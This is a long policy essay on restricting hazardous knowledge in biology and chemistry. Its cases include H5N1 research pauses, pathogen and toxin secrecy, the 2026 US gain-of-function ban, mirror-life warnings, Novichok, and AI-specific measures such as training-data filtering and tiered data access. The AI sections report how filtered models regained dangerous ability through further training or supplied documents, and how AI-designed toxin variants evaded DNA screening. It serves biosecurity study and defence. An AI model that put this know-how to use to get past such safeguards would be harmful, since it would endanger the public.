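Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In 2013 the US health department introduced special reviews for similar H5N1 proposals. One of the seven conditions was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If a virus would never arise naturally, studying it prepares defenders only for a danger that the research created.

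The government went further after a series of accidents in 2014. American government laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents happened during work to make a pathogen more dangerous, but they undermined the claim that the best laboratories could do such work safely. On 17 October the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could make an exception if the work was urgently needed.

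The health department ended its pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of research that might create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Over about seven years, the department reviewed four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

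A survey suggests that much more of this work was taking place. Of 361 biosafety professionals who responded, 63 said their institution did research that might create such a pathogen. Several people may have answered for the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If that doesn't explain the number, most of the research was escaping review. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring, because either way officials had no reliable picture of dangerous work under a rule that relied on people to recognise it.

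### A toxin sequence kept secret

In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported a new botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known. Hospitals can keep patients alive with supportive care, but *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016) notes that antitoxin is the only drug treatment that makes the illness milder and shorter. Existing antitoxins had failed to neutralise the new toxin in mice, so the California team published its discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until somebody had developed a treatment.

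This was in many ways a good case for delay. Very few people had the sequence, the bacterium came from a single patient, and a new antitoxin was a realistic goal. The team also made the problem public, so other laboratories could prepare. An attacker with the sequence would still have needed a lot of skill to produce the toxin.

Other scientists then found that the problem was much smaller than it had seemed. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a genetic study identified the toxin as a hybrid of two known types, and a further study showed that existing antitoxin could neutralise it. By the end of 2014 other researchers had published a draft genome of the bacterium.

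The secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the claim that justified it. With the sequence, they could have spotted the resemblance to known toxins sooner and tested the right antitoxin more carefully. The California team might have avoided this problem by promptly giving the sequence and samples to several laboratories that could test treatments, while keeping them from the public.

However, withholding the sequence was not obviously a mistake. The team had to decide before it knew a treatment worked. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that existing antitoxins are at least 20 times less efficient against this toxin than against the standard botulinum toxins, and *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* also warns of potential vulnerabilities in existing countermeasures. Nobody can know whether an attacker would have used the sequence during that year or so.

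### A genome released during an outbreak

Secrecy did much clearer harm at the start of the covid-19 pandemic. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by early January 2020, but the authorities had told them not to publish. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai completed its sequence on 5 January. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, posted it online with Zhang's agreement. The next day the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification".

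Scientists elsewhere used the genome almost immediately. German researchers published a diagnostic test within days. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, settled the design of a vaccine on 13 January. They gave the first dose to a volunteer on 16 March, 65 days after the release. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December.

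The published sequence could also have helped an attacker, since a Swiss laboratory used it to recreate the virus within weeks. But the virus was already spreading, so an attacker could have got it from a patient. Keeping the sequence secret would have greatly hindered the people designing tests and vaccines while doing very little to stop attackers. In the botulinum case, by contrast, a single laboratory held the bacterium and the only known patient was a baby.

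Openness before the outbreak also mattered. Vaccine designers worked so quickly partly because scientists had studied SARS and MERS for years and published their findings. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between the sequence and the vaccine, so releasing the genome a week earlier would probably have brought the vaccine forward by a week at most. That would still have been valuable, since by December 2020 official counts exceeded 10,000 deaths a day worldwide. Having tests earlier, while the outbreak was small, might have helped even more.

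The covid-19 case is therefore strong evidence for sharing the genome of a virus that is already circulating. It is much weaker evidence about whether to publish details of a virus that exists only in a laboratory, as the H5N1 viruses did.

### What the rules on dangerous pathogens cost

The United States also restricts access to the pathogens themselves, and these rules can slow research even if every result is public. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, which tightened controls on listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student in Connecticut who faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by the microbiologists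 Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules might leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on countermeasures.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for such harm in the scientific literature. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, counting papers and authors and tracing which institutions worked together. They also compared author turnover with that in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that was not a select agent.

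After 2002, more people published more papers in the field, new scientists kept arriving, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But authors also left the field faster, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* research. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

The largest change was in the cost of each paper, which Dias and colleagues found had risen to roughly two to five times its earlier level. For anthrax, The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports a fall from 17 papers per million dollars to 3, which raises the average cost of a paper from about $59,000 to $333,000.

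The laws probably don't explain all of that increase. The government poured money into biodefence after the anthrax letters, and some of it paid for buildings and equipment that could not produce papers immediately. A sudden rise in funding can also support less productive projects. Separating these effects would require a similar pathogen that received the same surge of money without the new rules, and *Klebsiella* did not receive that surge. The study is good evidence that research became less efficient, but weaker evidence of how much the rules contributed.

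It's also hard to tell how much the laws improved safety for their extra cost. There has been no comparable anthrax attack since 2001, but such attacks were rare before the laws too. The FBI concluded that the letters came from a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If so, the attacker already had the knowledge and the material. Vetting gives less protection against someone who has already passed it, though better records and continued checks may help.

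### The American funding ban of 2026

The covid-19 pandemic brought new attention to laboratory risks, particularly because NIH had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the Wuhan work was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein thinks they were largely arguing about a definition. Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant only research that required the department's special review.

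An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", and the policy of July 2026 defined the term. It bans funding for research on a biological agent if the work aims to achieve, or has a substantial risk of achieving, one of seven outcomes: making the agent more harmful, helping it overcome immunity or vaccines, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it spread or survive better, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making hosts more susceptible, or recreating an extinct agent. The ban applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences".

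The policy text, published by ASPR, sorts research into four groups:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes | Allowed if an independent board concludes that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research |
| Research in countries of concern, or by people or institutions of concern abroad | Banned |
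| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the risk |

Earlier American rules often relied on lists of pathogens. This one can apply to any agent, and a footnote includes creating "mirror organisms", which do not yet exist. The societal consequences can include an information hazard, so officials can consider what readers might learn from an experiment as well as what might escape from the laboratory. Scientists whose projects need review must plan safeguards, which can include telling journals about the risks before submitting a paper.

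Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A researcher whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The independent board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such danger. The policy does not ban dangerous research that others fund, but universities that take federal money must report it. The policy only encourages organisations that take no federal money to follow similar procedures.

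Before the policy appeared, NIH had already suspended more than 40 projects under the executive order, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. A letter from an NIH official listed another 172 that might be suspended. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff had removed projects they did not consider dangerous from the original list, and NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list. The paused projects therefore included some that NIH's own specialists had judged acceptable.

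Some suspensions are particularly hard to explain as protection against a pandemic. A Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), notes that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. It also describes suspended projects that studied antibodies against deadly viruses without directly using the viruses. A supporter of the ban could reply that an experiment might make tuberculosis resistant to antibiotics. That would justify stopping such experiments, but tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so pausing basic research on it also does harm.

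Supporters of the policy argue that scientists and their funders have long judged the risks of their own research too leniently. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that agencies would no longer be able to mark their own homework. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the explicit ban a first. Reason (2025) reported that the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function research, called the 2025 order a "major step". Other critics of the research were disappointed that the order did not ban funding immediately. The four reviews in seven years support the argument for an independent board, because the old system evidently depended too much on people volunteering their own projects.

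Critics doubt that scientists can tell what the policy forbids. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports his concern, because it states that the most dangerous research should not take place "in any circumstance", while a footnote tells readers to weigh the benefit of new medical countermeasures against the harm. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that researchers do experiments because they often can't predict the results.

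Epstein answers a similar objection to earlier rules by arguing that preventing a dangerous experiment requires a forecast, since waiting for the result would defeat the purpose. He is right, but harsher penalties make an uncertain forecast riskier for the scientist. A researcher who may lose five years of funding for missing a danger has a strong reason to avoid borderline experiments, including ones the board would have approved.

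In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM, a professional society of microbiologists, says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. The policy allows the development of essential medical products, but many countermeasures begin as basic research that isn't aimed at a product. In emergencies, the board can complete a review within 30 days instead of the usual 90. That may be quick enough for a slow outbreak, but it is much longer than the two days the covid-19 vaccine designers needed.

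The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, but by mid-November scientists still did not know exactly how NIH would apply the rules. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* listed the flagged research as paused until NIH set its own requirements. In October NIH also revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers consider this ban at odds with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Esvelt would probably see less of a loss, since he expects that most newly identified viruses will never cause a natural pandemic. But a ban on looking for new viruses is much broader than his proposal to stop scientists from identifying which viruses could cause a pandemic.

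### Naming mirror life before anyone can make it

The ban on creating mirror organisms began with a public warning. Many of life's molecules, including proteins and DNA, differ from their mirror images, as a left hand differs from a right. A mirror organism would be built from the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and asked scientists not to attempt it and funders not to pay for it.

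Some of the 38 had previously worked towards mirror life themselves. Esvelt, who wants scientists to keep quiet about new pandemic viruses, also signed. His two positions are compatible because people could already make such viruses, but nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and doing so would probably take well-funded laboratories years. The warning mattered most for scientists who might otherwise have made one for good reasons.

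A private warning could hardly have reached all of them. It would also have raised the problem in Bostrom's story about Szilard, who could not persuade physicists to stop without telling them why. The mirror life group could explain its reasons at fairly low risk because the explanation left most of the hard work of creating mirror life still to be done. Other scientists could also check the group's argument, whereas outsiders could not properly check claims about the botulinum toxin while its sequence was secret.

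The warning seems to have had a considerable effect. Scientists discussed it at several international meetings, and 19 months later the American government banned federal funding for making such organisms. The warning came before many careers or companies depended on the work, which probably made a ban easier to accept. The H5N1 debate began after researchers had made the viruses and had results to defend. But *Science* reports that researchers still disagree about mirror life, and some consider a ban premature.

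Any harm would be much harder to see, because a secret weapons programme could run for years before outsiders learned of it. The article may have drawn the attention of a government that had never considered mirror bacteria as a weapon, and the long report explains which natural defences might fail. Scientists had discussed mirror organisms publicly long before 2024, but Bostrom's point about attention hazards still applies, since 38 experts had now singled them out as unusually dangerous.

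A public warning is less suitable when the danger is closer. If a small group could make the organism within months, publication might reach that group before funders or governments had agreed on a response. The case for speaking openly therefore depends heavily on the estimate that the organism is a decade away, and better tools could shorten that time. The American ban doesn't bind other countries or companies that use their own money, so preventing the work still depends partly on scientists elsewhere finding the warning convincing.

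## Keeping biological data from AI models and sharing it with vetted users

A paper about a dangerous virus helps only people who find and understand it. If a developer trains an AI model on the paper's data, people who have never read the paper may be able to use that data. A ban on funding new experiments doesn't prevent this, because models can learn from data that is already public.

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text or DNA, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to improve the predictions. The weights hold patterns from millions of documents in one file, rather than the documents themselves, which is why a chatbot can come close to assembling scattered threat knowledge. A model trained on genomes can also learn which genetic sequences tend to work, even if no paper explains this, and so predict the effects of a mutation. Databases raise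 a similar problem. Judd (2026) warns in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that combining individually harmless records could help someone reconstruct the characteristics of a pathogen.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous questions and withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them or stop people from modifying them. Developers can therefore deal with dangerous knowledge most reliably before release, and some have tried to keep it out of the training data.

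### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

Evo 2, released in February 2025, is a model trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model then did poorly at predicting how well different versions of human-infecting viruses function. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses.

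These results suggest that withholding data can remove an ability, but defenders lose it too. A model that predicts which mutations will help a virus escape immunity could help someone design a more dangerous virus or a better vaccine. In some cases, researchers have partly restored abilities that developers had removed by withholding data. Withholding data is therefore more likely to stop people with little expertise than a skilled team.

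Keeping biological data from AI models is also rare. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts the Evo models among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some make their best guess.

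### Filtering the text a chatbot learns from

Developers of chatbots can instead remove documents about dangerous subjects from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch on the same collection of text with different parts removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

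The first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main training data and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and discarded only those it classified as relevant, which cut the loss there to 4.96 per cent. The second program therefore classified nearly half of the documents flagged in that stage as harmless. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

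O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard version of this test, almost as much as the 50 per cent their unfiltered model reached. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and in a second test they prevented the models from comparing the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

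The filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models substantially resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. But 10,000 steps is not many, and an attacker who could run that many could probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the material was fairly harmless.

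A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models summaries of the relevant papers, the models answered questions about them well. This is a serious limitation because many chatbots can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the documents anyway. That is only partly reassuring, since much of a chatbot's value comes from combining and explaining what it finds.

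They had more success against this problem with circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts how a model processes a dangerous subject. It stopped models from using the summaries, but even harmless further training soon undid it. Using both methods gave better protection than either alone, though no model withstood further training and supplied documents together. They also taught models false facts about biological threats, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores.

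Filtering seems better suited to facts than to behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas specific scientific facts come from few documents. If so, threat knowledge is a good candidate for filtering. But their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, which might be able to work out some missing facts from the remaining text.

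Filtering could also make managed access easier for companies that keep their weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only when a trusted user needs it. A vaccine researcher could then use the same model as an anonymous customer, but with access to the library.

### A weakness in the screening of DNA orders

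A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Researchers usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, and many companies check these orders for toxins and pathogens. Their software has mainly compared orders with known natural sequences. AI design tools can weaken this check by generating proteins that have a familiar shape but an unfamiliar sequence.

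In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Working only on computers, they used open-source AI tools to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin. Two synthesis companies agreed to run the sequences through their screening software, which missed them. Horvitz says in a Microsoft Research podcast that they told a few trusted contacts and the White House science office, where one official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity.

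They then formed a confidential group with synthesis companies and the makers of screening software. Others could have found the same weakness because the AI tools were public. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including in the group. Secrecy was still useful against people who had not thought of trying the experiment.

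Wittmann recalls that the major screening programs had a patch within a week or two. A patch for ricin might not have worked for other proteins, so the group generated 76,080 variants of 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). Four developers of screening software tested their programs on these variants. Before the patch, results varied widely, and some programs flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the original programs missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the programs were patched, about 3 per cent still got through.

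Around July 2024, the group told synthesis companies around the world about the weakness and where to get the updates. That December, it published a preprint that left out many details. The full paper by Wittmann and colleagues, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

The group had judged the variants by their predicted shapes without making any of them, so the figures don't show how many would have been toxic. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, later made variants of harmless proteins in a laboratory. Some had the right predicted shape but didn't work. The researchers concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and evaded screening. An attacker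 would therefore probably have had to order and test many variants, and each order would have given the updated software another chance to flag the attempt.

Better tools could change this, because existing designs still mostly resemble natural proteins in some way, while future ones might do the same harm without resembling anything on a list. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the two synthesis companies, noted that the tools in the study were already two years old when the paper came out, and wants someone to repeat the work every six months. Screening is also voluntary, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines, so an update protects only against people who order from a company that screens.

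### Sharing the details with some readers

Once the updates were in place, the group still had to decide how much to publish. Some experts wanted to publish everything so that others could check and build on the work. Some wanted to withhold anything an attacker might use. The reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the sensitive details the group had left out.

This was much like the H5N1 dispute of 2012, when redaction failed partly because nobody had a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. This time the group set up a way to do so with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. It divided the sensitive material into three tiers: the altered sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the code that generated them. The second tier is more dangerous than the first because an attacker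 could use the record to choose which sequences to try.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says rejected applicants will get the reasons and can dispute them. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) reports that Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and that the rules allow material to be released once the risk has fallen. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

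The process deliberately followed coordinated disclosure in software, but it differed at several steps:

| Step | A typical software flaw | The weakness in DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher finds a mistake in a program | Two researchers find that screening misses altered toxins |
| First warning | The finder tells the vendor | The finders tell two synthesis companies, trusted contacts and the White House science office |
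| Deadline | Often 90 days | None |
| Testing the repair | The finder can run the exploit again | The group checks whether the software flags variants, but doesn't know which variants work |
| Distribution | Users install a patch, which reveals the flaw to attackers | An industry body tells its members where to get the updates |
| Publication | Usually the full details | A partial preprint, then a full paper with three restricted tiers |
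| Remaining danger | Mainly computers without the patch | Variants the software still misses, and suppliers that don't screen |

Distribution was easier than for most software. The industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries, so the group could reach many defenders without telling the public. Swire expects secrecy to work well in cases like this. Companies outside the consortium may have had to wait longer.

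The lack of a deadline did little harm to the repair, because the screening companies wanted to fix the problem and did so quickly. Deciding what to publish and how took much longer, between a year and a half and two years according to Wittmann. Outside researchers had less evidence to examine during that time, and Alexanian recalls that people found the argument more convincing once they could see data. With IBBIS's system in place, the next group should be able to publish sooner.

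There is good reason to keep some of the material restricted even after the repair. An exploit loses most of its value once everyone has installed the patch, but a list of altered toxins would still be useful to someone who had found a supplier that didn't screen orders. This case is probably the clearest example in biology of defenders using the time that controlled knowledge gave them. An attacker may have found the weakness first, but the defenders repaired most of it before the public heard of it.

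### Proposed tiers for data about pathogens

IBBIS controls access to one study's material. Bloomfield and colleagues want similar controls on a whole class of new data, before AI developers can train on it. They argue that computing power and code are now widely available, while biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), discussing a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are also scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Much of the data that would make future models dangerous may therefore not exist yet.

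Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) depend on what a model could learn from the data:

| Tier | What it covers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
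| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

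Researchers would bring their programs to the secure environment, but they could not take out the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights might contain the protected information.

In the United States, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data under the board's rules before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike the funding ban of 2026, the rules would also bind private companies.

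*Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Pannu, estimates that the proposal would restrict only about 1 per cent of biological data, but this could include a large share of what a virologist needs every day.

The proposal would also make filtering more effective. If a developer leaves dangerous data out of a model's training, anyone who wants to put the knowledge back needs to find that data, and the tiers would make it harder to get. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting data this way could make it safer to publish model weights.

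They acknowledge that the higher tiers rest on a guess that models must learn from data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. But some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from public sequences, restricting the new data will achieve much less.

The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would produce, but use the same phrase to define four of their own tiers. They want the board to replace the phrase with objective criteria, such as the virus family and the amount of data. Without such criteria, scientists would face the same uncertainty they do under the 2026 funding policy.

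### Objections from open science

Data controls could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the tiers might have covered much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and avoid antibodies. The proposal includes an exemption for significant outbreaks, which largely answers this objection once officials recognise one. But some earlier research, like the work on SARS and MERS that sped up the covid-19 vaccines, might still require approval.

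Medical research offers some evidence about how such approval affects research. UK Biobank shares genetic and health data from 500,000 people with researchers worldwide, and Judd credits it with more than 18,000 publications. The US government's All of Us programme has enrolled over 750,000 people and has two levels of access. The lower level requires researchers to accept an online agreement, and the higher level requires ethics training and proof that they belong to an institution. Managed access can clearly support a lot of science, but other American committees that control genetic data have taken months to decide on requests, and scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary and were hard to appeal.

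A leak from UK Biobank would mainly harm participants' privacy, while a leak of threat knowledge could endanger everyone. A shared store of the most dangerous data would be an obvious target for thieves, so Judd recommends leaving each agency's data where it is and letting approved researchers search across the collections. Secure environments may also struggle with large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues note that existing ones work well for health research but have not supported very large training runs, and that small laboratories would need public money to use them.

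The proposal would leave existing public data alone. Judd points out that American law controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases. Withdrawing them would not work because people have already copied them, and it would draw attention to the ones that mattered. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise a laboratory abroad could publish equivalent data, and the restrictions would mainly affect scientists in the countries that had them.

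### What is in use

The IBBIS system and the access rules that protect medical privacy at UK Biobank and All of Us are in operation. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 chose to exclude viral data. The broader proposals have gained support but not legal force. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, set out the tiers. In May, Judd wrote that no legislation had created the Web of Biological Data, a single point of access to federally funded data that a congressional commission had recommended in 2025.

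Controls on the models themselves are at a similar stage. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to each tool's risk, but Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, wrote a month later that NTI had yet to define the risk tiers or build a platform to demonstrate them. In August, RAND researchers also called for tiered access to tools and data. Their lead author, Steph Guerra, said in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that biological data was still "freely out there and open".

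## Chemistry: secret agents, hazardous sites and control of materials

Much of the most dangerous knowledge in chemistry became public long ago. Armies used chlorine and mustard gas in the First World War, and in the 1930s German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, which disrupt the body's control of its muscles and organs. Governments can't withdraw knowledge that is already in thousands of libraries, so they mainly control chemicals, equipment and sites.

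Governments have still tried to keep some chemical knowledge from spreading. Two of the best-documented cases involve a family of Soviet nerve agents and the worst accidents that could happen at American chemical plants.

### Nerve-agent patents

In the mid-1970s Britain and the United States declassified patents on VX, a nerve agent from the 1950s. Newspapers reported in early 1975 that anyone could read the British patent in a public library.

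Nobody seems to have traced an attack to these patents. Aum Shinrikyo killed a man with VX in 1994, and assassins used it in 2017 to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. But Aum's chemists could draw on a large open literature, and a state with its own weapons programme hardly needs a patent.

The risk of publishing the patent still outweighed the benefit. Doctors treat nerve-agent poisoning according to what the agent does to the body, so a manufacturing patent hardly helps them, but it might save an attacker some work. If publication did little harm, that was probably because attackers also needed materials, equipment and a way to avoid poisoning themselves.

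### A treaty that relies on lists

The main control on chemical weapons is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that the treaty bans the intentional use of any chemical to harm people or animals through its toxicity. This rule, called the general-purpose criterion, covers even substances that nobody has invented yet.

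Inspectors can't look for everything, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals. Members must declare certain work with listed chemicals and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The strictest list, Schedule 1, covers chemicals with few or no uses except in weapons.

Controlling materials can require governments to publish knowledge about threats, because inspectors, customs officers and chemical companies need to know what to look for. But attackers can also use a public list to learn which substances governments consider most dangerous. Reluctance to publish this knowledge helped keep the Novichok nerve agents off the lists of controlled chemicals for more than twenty years.

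### How the Novichok agents stayed secret

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok ("newcomer") agents in the 1970s. McLeish writes in *The Skripal case* that Western defence officials suspected the Soviet Union wanted weapons that it could hide within commercial industry and that would defeat Western detectors and protective equipment.

Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who had worked in the programme, wrote about it in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published an article in *Moscow News*. They revealed the weapon's existence but not how to make it. Security officers arrested both men the next month. They released Fyodorov the same day, according to The Moscow Times' *Unwelcome Return of State Secrets*, but kept Mirzayanov in prison for 11 days.

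The government then had to find a law Mirzayanov had broken. According to *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an account written while he awaited trial, the prime minister signed a secret decree in March 1993 that retroactively made his disclosures a crime. In January 1994 Mirzayanov refused to attend a closed trial, which he called a Stalinist farce, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that his arrest was expected. Prosecutors dropped the charges that March after American protests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994).

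The prosecution drew attention to the secret and made it more credible. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, argued that unless Russia dropped the case, people would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. Russian officials did not deny everything at the time. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, an adviser to President Yeltsin, told a reporter, "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules." According to the reporter's account in the NZ Herald, Russia maintained that it could research chemical weapons for defence and had no duty to report an agent it was not stockpiling.

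Western governments also kept quiet. Costanzi and Koblentz write that these governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty, for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and helping others make the weapons. In a news story excerpted in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, Koblentz adds that governments feared having to regulate ingredients the chemical industry used. So they stayed silent only partly to keep threat knowledge from attackers.

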